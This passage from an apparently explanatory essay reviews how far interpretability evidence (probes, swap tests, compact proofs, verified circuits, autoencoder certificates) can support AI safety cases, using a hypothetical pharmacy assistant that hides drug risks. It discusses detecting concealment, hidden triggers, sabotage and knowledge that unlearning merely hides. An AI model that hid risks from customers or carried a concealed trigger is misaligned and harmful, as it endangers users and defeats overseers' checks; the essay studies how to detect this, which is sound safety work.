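The test changed the interpretation of some ordinary probing results. Probes trained on BERT, an older Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish any layer's results from those of probes on 100 random copies. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies. A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places.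 The vectors for the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Probes on the trained model's final layers still did clearly better than probes on random layers, so they had found something the layers had learned.

The pharmacy's developer could easily run this test. Suppose the concealment probe correctly classifies 99% of the transcripts from the real assistant, and an equivalent probe correctly classifies 97% when the same transcripts are run through random copies. Almost all of the probe's accuracy would then not depend on anything the assistant has learned, as we would expect if the probe were picking up the words of the instruction to conceal. A large gap would be more encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the probe detects concealment, because the assistant has learned many other things that could help separate the transcripts.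 The paper describes correction for random networks as a low bar.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to the theorem is to forbid lookup tables, and Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem doesn't arise if φ has to be linear. The memorising network shows why. The linear maps in their experiments are essentially rotations, and with a rotation, a swap can only move the first activation a fixed fraction c of the way towards its value in the other run. To pass the swap in the table's second row, c must be at least 0.5, so that the activation moves from 1 to a number that rounds to 2. To pass the swap in the last row, c can be at most 0.25, so that the activation, which starts at 4, still rounds to 4. No rotation does both, so the linear test correctly rejects the algorithm.

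Restricting the method to linear maps requires an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and a linear method may miss concepts stored in more complicated shapes. A safety case can therefore use a positive linear result more easily than a negative one. If a linear map shows that the assistant looks up each interaction before answering, and the map also works on new drug names, that is evidence about how the assistant works. If linear methods find no algorithm for hiding risks, the assistant may still have one in a form that they can't detect. To rely on that negative result, the developer has to support the bridging premise that concepts of this kind are linear in this model.

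A less rigid reply is to allow complex maps but trust simple ones more. An eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout the training of the 410-million-weight model, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, as the model learned to identify the recipient, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. Only the simple maps' accuracy rose with the model's ability. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn the intuition that simple maps deserve more trust into a formal argument, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Researchers who study probes never settled the same debate about complexity and accuracy. Still, a developer could report the accuracy for maps of every size, alongside the results for random copies, which would be far more informative than one high score from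 a map that the developer chose after seeing the results.

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations don't need to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions, and they use whichever is convenient. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view, but recommends that researchers report every explanation that survives their tests, not an arbitrary one.

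This reply works for a safety case if all the surviving explanations support the subclaim. The 45,500 explanations of the two-bit network all give the same answers on its four inputs, so a subclaim about those answers doesn't depend on which explanation is right. It doesn't require an explanation at all, since anyone can test four inputs. Explanations become valuable when there are too many inputs to test, but then explanations that agree on every test may disagree on the untested inputs. The reply fails completely if the developer intends to monitor or disable one particular mechanism, because the choice of mechanism then matters.

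### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure whether high swap accuracy is evidence for an algorithm, for a given kind of map and type of task. They would need networks whose methods they already knew, perhaps because they had set the weights by hand or trained the networks to work in a certain way. Half the networks would use the algorithm, and the other half would solve the same task differently. A second team, without knowing which were which, would fix the type and size of the map in advance and test it on names or numbers not used to fit it.

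Suppose the map scores above 95% on nine out of ten networks that use the algorithm, and on one out of ten that don't. A score above 95% on a new network would multiply the odds that it uses the algorithm by nine, if the new network resembles those in the experiment. If the map scored above 95% on nine out of ten networks in both groups, such a score from that kind of map would not be evidence that a network uses the algorithm, even though the definition behind the result is exact.

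A random network is too easy a comparison, because nobody is proposing to deploy one. The pharmacy's developer needs to know whether the analysis would give a different result for a competent assistant that hides risks. If the developer trained several such assistants and they passed the analysis as often as honest ones, the analysis would add nothing to the safety case.

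## Can a bound on a real model be tight enough to use?

A proved bound on a model's behaviour can rule something out and still be too loose for a particular safety case. A developer who must show that an assistant hides risks from fewer than one customer in a million can't rely on a proof that the rate is below one in 20, even if the assistant never hides anything. A tight enough bound may still fail in deployment if its assumptions don't hold there.

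### From an explanation to a proof

The clearest case is a tiny network that picks the largest of four numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 of these models on whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer and about 8,300 weights. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to test them all, and the models answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

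The researchers then worked out how the models pick the largest number. A model gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Each number scores about 1.236 higher than the number one below it, so it gets e^1.236, or about 3.4, times as much attention. On the input 50, 49, 20, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 about 23%. The model copies the numbers into its answer in these proportions, so it answers 50.

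This explanation leaves out two effects. A number's position slightly affects its score, and the last number also influences the answer by a route that bypasses attention. Experiments showed that these effects hardly matter. Removing the effect of position on the scores changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

To get a proof, the researchers had to assume that any effect they didn't calculate exactly did as much harm as it could. Suppose that for some input, copying gives the right answer a lead of 12 points over its nearest rival, and the direct route can never favour a rival by more than 8. The model is then right whatever the direct route does, so the researchers don't have to calculate that route's exact effect. If the lead is only 6 points, they have to count the input as a mistake, even though the model may well get it right.

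Each proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, the number can't exceed the model's true accuracy. The program's computation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations.

### What a shorter proof costs

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. Five of them show the trade-off:

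| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% |
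| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention and the direct route | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 28.3% |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average, because this means that a model that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on the original one. For the input 7, 12, 50, 31, the simpler inputs all end in 31, have 50 as their largest number, and contain at most one of 7 and 12. The number of simpler inputs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, which gives the proof its name. The proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower.

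The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they depend much more on the explanation. They use the finding that larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is, and assume the worst case for everything else. The first of them needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it proves is 25 points lower. Other sub-cubic strategies proved an accuracy of almost zero.

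The bounds were also tighter for models that the explanation fitted better. One group of strategies treats the attention scores as varying only with the size of the number. In models where this was closer to the truth, the same strategy gave a higher proven accuracy with the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that the bounds measure understanding.

The compact proofs are weaker as evidence about the models' accuracy. The 95.3% bound leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. A plain test does better, as it did against the compression bounds for judges. If a model gets 99.92% of 10,000 random inputs right, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 98.7% on its accuracy, with 95% confidence.

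A claim about every input, like the one made for the pharmacy's kiosk, needs a bound of 100%. A bound of 95.3% would leave nearly 4 quadrillion of the kiosk's 80 quadrillion combinations without a guarantee.

### How small errors make a bound vacuous

Most of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the model that nobody has explained. The attention scores are the product of four matrices calculated from the weights. Gross and colleagues removed the parts of each matrix that they could describe simply. The remainders looked like noise, and the researchers needed to know how far this noise could raise one number's score relative to another's.

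Multiplying the four remainders together gives the exact answer, about 2 on average across the models. On the same scale, each step from one number to the next is worth about 7 (1.236 × √32), so noise of this size can't change which number gets the most attention. But full multiplication is the expensive step that the shortest proofs have to avoid. The alternative is to measure each remainder separately and multiply the measurements:

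| Method | Sum | Largest shift the noise could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the answer | none | 2.0 |
| Multiply the matrices, then use the most the product can stretch a vector | 8.4 × √2 | 11.8 |
| Use the most each matrix can stretch a vector | 3.79 × 1.53 × 1.51 × 3.78 × √2 | 46.8 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix | 9.92 × 4.43 × 4.36 × 9.85 × √2 | 2,670 |

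The √2 is there because the comparison involves two numbers. Going from 0 to 63 changes the score by only about 63 × 7, or 440. If the noise could shift a score by 2,670, nobody can prove that 63 gets more attention than 0. The bound on accuracy is then vacuous, even though the measurements in the last row and the inequality that combines them are correct.

A cleverer method brought the figure down to 5.7 for one model. The version of it that avoids all the costly multiplication gave 97.

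The separate measurements overstate the error because they allow for the worst case, in which the noise in each matrix lines up with the noise in the next in the most harmful way. In the trained models, the errors mostly cancel. The overstatement multiplies across layers, so a factor of two at each of 26 layers would become a factor of about 67 million in total.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers. If they are right, even a much better prover will often have to choose between a long proof and a loose bound.

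### A test for explanations

Later work treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, whatever method produced them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a problem that Wu and colleagues took up in 2024. Two research groups had produced apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. To compare them with compact proofs, researchers can write a verifier based on each explanation and see which verifier proves a higher accuracy for the same amount of computation.

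This test is harder to pass than the swap test, which any algorithm can pass on any network if the map between them is flexible enough. A researcher could still describe a network with a giant lookup table, but checking the table would take about as long as running the network on every input, so the proof would be no shorter than brute force.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, using criteria from the philosophy of science such as accuracy and simplicity. They concluded that compact proofs are a promising approach. Their main reservation is that nobody yet knows how to apply the method to much larger models and still get a bound that isn't vacuous. This reservation is more credible because Jaburi has a stake in the method, having contributed the text of one proof to the original paper and led a later paper on it.

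### Circuits that provably match the network

A more modest aim is to prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network. Researchers usually look for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. The circuit and the network may still behave differently on inputs that differ only slightly from the samples.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with two outputs. They then use a verifier, a program that computes certificates, to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. They offer guarantees about three things:

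- **Inputs.** The circuit matches the network on every image within a small distance of the given images.
- **The rest of the network.** The circuit still matches if the parts outside it take any activations that some image in a given region would produce.
- **Size.** The circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses of increasing strength.

The senses differ because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose a network outputs a bit x₂, and a circuit computes the exclusive or of x₂ and two copies of another bit, x₁. The two copies cancel, so the circuit also outputs x₂. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working, so a search that tries removing one part at a time would stop before finding the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions under which their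 guarantees have that property.

The tests covered four small vision networks. The largest has about 270,000 weights, and the one for handwritten digits has 31 neurons and 10,479 weights. When the verifier checked circuits found by sampling, the usual approach, it confirmed the guarantee about inputs for between 9.5% and 46.5% of them, depending on the network. All the circuits from the new method necessarily passed, because it removes a part only after the verifier has proved that the part can be removed. The more informative result is that the proved circuits were not much bigger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampled ones. Finding each proved circuit took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for a sampled one.

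These guarantees hold for only a small range of inputs. Each circuit is proved only for inputs close to three images, and for handwritten digits each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 0.05, the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. The guarantee remains true as the region grows, because a circuit that contains the whole network always matches it, but the circuit explains less as it takes in more of the network, and eventually explains nothing.

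### Certificates for a language model's features

Proofs about the internals of full-sized language models are more recent. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied five open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Gemma 2 2B with 2.6 billion. They examined sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders have a similar design but approximate the output of one of the model's blocks.

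They first asked how much the active features change when someone rewords a sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia and paraphrased them at three strengths: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a chosen word, and having a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the activations at the chosen word and drew a box around them, from the lowest to the highest value of each activation. Then they searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence.

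When the search swapped in a single synonym, the equivalent of about 11 of the 20 features remained in GPT-2's autoencoders, averaged over the layers. After a full rewrite, about 5 remained. Gemma 2 2B's autoencoders were steadier, with about 17 remaining after a synonym and 14 after a rewrite. In GPT-2's worst layer, only about 2 of the 20 remained after a rewrite.

These figures come from a determined search, not from ordinary rewording. The search could combine the extremes of different activations, so the point it found need not correspond to any sentence. Ladner and Althoff also note that GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Some of the changes in features may therefore have accurately reflected a change in how the model treated the sentence.

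Stable features would not be enough for a guarantee. As Ladner and Althoff point out, an autoencoder that always showed the same safe features would be perfectly stable and would reveal nothing about the model. They therefore certify how closely the autoencoder copies the model. Their certificate states that, for every point h in the box and every activation i,

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ,

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The verifier carries the box through the autoencoder, using a more precise version of the upper and lower limits in a simple certificate, and a search finds the smallest δ that it can prove. This took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

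In an early layer of GPT-2, the proved δ was below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrases caused. Both δ and the actual errors that the researchers found by attacking the autoencoders grew in later layers, so looseness in the verifier's bound can't fully explain the growth in δ.

### A bound that is 90% tighter

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6, with a penalty for every error that the verifier couldn't rule out. The median bound fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, with about 14 active features per input instead of 74.

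They report that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹. The factor is so large mostly because GPT-2 has 768 activations at each layer, and the volume is proportional to δ raised to the power 768. Halving δ would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10²³¹. The 90% reduction in δ is the more useful figure, but the median δ after retraining was still about 50, while a typical sentence's box extended only about 0.7 from its centre in any one activation. The certificate therefore allowed errors about 70 times as large as the variation it was meant to cover.

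The improvement also depended on the size of the box. When the researchers used the same box size for every sentence, retraining tightened the median bound by 40% to 70% at the three larger sizes but made it nearly three times looser at the smallest.

Retraining did little to guarantee that the features themselves would stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could overtake it anywhere in the box, and only two or three of the original 20 met this condition. The others may also stay, but this hasn't been proven. If the pharmacy's developer relied on a concealment feature in such an autoencoder, that feature would probably lack this guarantee.

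The verifier also had trouble with larger dictionaries. The autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model, have 131,072 features per layer, of which 32 are active at a time. For full rewrites at layer 1, the verifier typically couldn't determine the on/off state of about 131,037 of them. It could still bound the reconstruction error, but it could establish almost nothing about which features an auditor would see.

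Each of these certificates covers only one layer. The researchers built each box from activations recorded at that layer, because tracing every possible input through the earlier layers would give limits too wide to use. A paraphrase they didn't record may produce activations outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. Ladner and Althoff plan to link the layers by proving that every output of one block falls inside the next block's box. At GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small for this, and enlarging them loosens the bounds. Ladner and Althoff suggest that developers could retrain the models as well as the autoencoders to make them easier to verify.

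### Larger models, weaker properties

The results so far combine strong properties with tiny networks, or large models with weak properties:

| Work | Largest network | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | about 8,300 weights | The whole model's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | about 270,000 weights | Agreement between a circuit and the network near three images |
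| Ladner and Althoff | 2.6 billion weights | One layer's reconstruction error, near the recorded paraphrases of one sentence |

The strongest property proved is the accuracy of the model that picks the largest of four numbers, because it concerns the model's behaviour on every possible input. The largest model with a proof is Gemma 2 2B, but that proof concerns the autoencoder's errors, not the model's behaviour. Generalisation bounds cover the behaviour of language models with billions of weights, but only statistically and mostly without using the models' internals.

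### Estimating what nobody can prove

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, has been developing this idea. Its starting point is a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless someone has given a reason to think otherwise, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages:

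E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

A heuristic estimate starts from this assumption and changes when someone points out a relationship between the quantities. So, unlike a correct proof, a correct heuristic estimate can be overturned by new arguments.

The four noisy matrices allow a rough trial of the idea. Let the overall size of a matrix be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the worst case, the size of the product is the product of the four sizes, or about 1,888. But neighbouring matrices share 32 dimensions. If the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the next, only about 1/32 of the squared size survives each of the three multiplications, which gives

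1,888 / √(32³) ≈ 10.4.

The true size was 13.1 on average. The estimate is about a fifth too low, while the worst-case figure is 144 times too high.

For a safety case, an estimate that is slightly too low could be a more serious problem than a bound that is far too high, because the bound can't make an unsafe system look safe. The estimate also depends on a bridging premise, that the unexplained parts are unrelated. This is plausible for noise left over from ordinary training, but much less so for a hidden trigger, where parts that look like noise on their own combine to cause harm on a particular input. Heuristic estimates are therefore better suited to accidental failures than to sabotage or deliberate deception.

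A blind test like the one proposed for swap accuracy could measure how serious this weakness is. Researchers would take a set of networks small enough to compute the true failure rates by brute force, and plant hidden triggers in half of them. A second team would estimate the failure rates, and the researchers would compare those estimates with the true rates.

### Bounding the details that an explanation leaves out

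Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to borrow renormalisation, a framework physicists use to average out a system's fine detail step by step while keeping the quantities that matter at a larger scale. Something similar seems to happen with sparse autoencoders. A small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, which splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others in a larger dictionary. For many purposes the coarse feature is enough, as long as the missing detail can't change the result much.

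Greenspan and colleagues hope for a guarantee called separation of scales. Under it, once an analyst has described the coarse features, no change confined to the fine detail could alter a chosen measure of safety by more than a small amount ε. This would address the problem that defeated the shortest compact proofs, because the analyst could ignore the noise with an error of at most ε.

The paper is a research agenda and, despite its title, doesn't prove such a guarantee for any network. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first rigorous results in toy models under restricted conditions, and they think a probabilistic statement is more achievable than a strict bound. They acknowledge that neural networks may lack some of the structure that makes renormalisation powerful in physics, and that nobody yet knows the right notion of scale for a network.

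In the meantime, they suggest disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions in a model and checking whether the measure of safety changes much. A large change would show that the coarse description had left out something important. A small change would be encouraging, but it would cover only the disturbances the researchers tried.

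## Do findings about internals hold on new inputs and tasks?

A certificate states which inputs it covers, but researchers usually discover the limits of an experimental finding about a model's internals only when someone tries it on new text or uses it for a new purpose. The features that changed when Ladner and Althoff reworded a sentence are a mild example. In several better-known cases, a later test changed how researchers interpreted the original result.

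### One neuron, three meanings

Barez and colleagues recount that early work on networks' internals was largely manual. People examined individual neurons and described what each seemed to respond to, usually by collecting the sentences that activated it most and looking for what they had in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer across several collections of text. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked what particular songs meant. In Wikipedia passages, they described dated events, such as an air battle in 1940, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

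The problem was general, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences. They found one in 80% of the lists of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in 14% of lists drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the lists of sentences furthest along random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special. The researchers' main explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will then tend to resemble one another.

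Some meanings did carry over between collections. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. It did in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. If the groups were in random order, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million. So BERT has directions that relate consistently to particular words, but lists of top sentences are a poor way to find them. A developer who labels features using Wikipedia text has to check the labels again on customers' messages.

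### A swap that creates its own pathway

Swapping activations between runs is a stronger test than reading the sentences with the highest activations, because it shows an effect on the output. It can still mislead when researchers swap only a single direction and use a computer search to find the one with the largest effect.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Take the task in which a model has to work out who receives a gift, and suppose that one layer has only two activations. The first is 2 if the giver's name comes first in the sentence and −2 if it comes second, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, although later layers would respond if it changed. This layer has no influence on the answer. Now swap the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from run A, with activations (2, 0), into run B, with activations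 (−2, 0):

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2).

The second activation has moved from 0 to 2, so the answer can change as it would if the layer carried the order of the names. But the diagonal combines two directions. The first tracks the order but has no effect, and the second affects the answer but doesn't track anything. Swapping either direction alone leaves the answer unchanged.

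Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model. It was in an MLP block, a part of the transformer that processes each token separately, and earlier work had found that this block contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that most MLP blocks between two components that pass a feature along will contain a direction like this. A mathematically equivalent description is that the block represents the order of the names twice, in two directions whose effects cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many blocks would contain such a pair.

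Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject good ones. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Even if they are right, the two-activation example still shows that a successful swap doesn't prove that a model ordinarily uses the direction. A safety case that cites such a swap should also report the results of swapping the parts of the direction separately.

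### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have also used swaps to find where a model stores facts. They run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give one component the activations it had on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component seems to matter for recalling the location. It was natural to assume that editing the weights there was also the way to change the fact.

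In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested that assumption. They found that edits also worked in layers where the swaps had not located the fact, and that the swaps were almost no help in choosing a layer to edit. One possible explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that a small edit to a weight matrix can open a dormant pathway, much as a swap along one direction can, whether or not the fact was there to begin with. The component does affect the answer on the tested prompts, and the edit does change the answer, but the second result does not follow from the first. Later work also found that editing one fact often left logically related facts unchanged.

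Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalise the lesson. They sort claims about internals by the kind of evidence they need, using refusal of harmful requests as their example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Someone can read refusal off this layer | Whether the layer plays any part in refusing |
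| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's usual mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new attacks |
| For one harmful request that the model obeyed, a particular change would have made it refuse | The claim about that one run | Whether the same change would work on other requests |

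This distinction matters when a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score on a test of that knowledge is therefore evidence of how the model performs on that test, but a safety case based on the knowledge being gone needs more evidence, because further training or an untried prompt might bring it back.

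### Probes that look for truth

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a model treats as true without any labelled examples. They turned each question q into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They then trained a probe p, which gives each statement a probability of being true, to make this quantity small:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

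The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Across ten datasets, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, so the method looked promising for models whose answers might not reflect the information they contain.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that truth is far from the only thing that fits. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let h(q) be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) scores

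(h(q) − h(q))² + min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0,

which is a perfect score. The researchers then added one of two irrelevant words, at random, to each of a set of film reviews. The probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether the reviewer had liked the film.

This theorem would be useful in a safety case as a defeater. It shows that a low training loss can't establish that a probe has found truth, so the developer needs labelled examples. Labels aren't enough either. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that probes that did well on one set of statements could fail on simple negations of them. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced such failures to a second direction, which depends on whether a statement is negated, and got better results across several models by accounting for it. So there is good evidence that models carry readable information about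 the truth of simple statements, but much less that a probe trained on such statements would recognise a lie about a drug interaction in the middle of a long conversation.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

If sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, probes built on their features should need less data and work better on new inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification datasets, under conditions where good features should help most: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on some datasets. But adding them to the ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset.

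Google DeepMind's team reported a similar result the same year for a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of message absent from its training data. A probe restricted to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

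The features may do worse because the autoencoder loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers tended to report the damage on a linear scale, which made it look small.

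These comparisons show that autoencoders are a poor choice when a developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They don't test the other main use of autoencoders, which is to suggest things nobody thought to look for. Even so, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus mainly on breaking networks down completely into features, has moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

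### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had given up on interpreting individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in a vision model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. If so, researchers would need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

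Evidence against this picture accumulated during 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that the hidden units of MLP blocks describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata) argued that most neurons had been understandable all along. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that was a misreading, because no later neuron reads the combination back out.

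Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools, and some from a changed view of what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which Cammarata regards as the ordinary extension of one job to related text. The essay acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on such judgements and on how many weak activations one includes.

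A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in part of another Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random ones. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a much harder test than finding a pattern in ten sentences. The researchers still found some neurons that really do mix unrelated concepts.

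In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the Gospel writer John. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

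The new results don't overturn the findings about BERT, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the entries of a layer's output, not the hidden units of an MLP block. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its results) but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that compression is more necessary in the residual stream and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the older picture is wrong about MLP neurons but roughly right about the activations that most probes read.

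### What the replies found

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured the share of neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, and a larger model may therefore be harder to read in full even if its neurons are cleaner.

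The inneratom-ai group also found that Goodfire's figure depended on which neurons were counted. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons and to one shared group that is always on, which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%. The inneratom-ai group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, but plans a labelling study.

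The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Whether the descriptions hold on such unusual text is the question that matters most for safety. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary prose might behave differently on a jailbreak, since neuron 221 behaved differently when the researchers changed only the source of the sentences.

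### A safety case built on the older picture

Suppose the pharmacy's developer had argued that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that autoencoder features are therefore the right units in which to search for concealment. It is now doubtful that MLP neurons do mix unrelated concepts. Even if they did, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an autoencoder could fail to separate those concepts.

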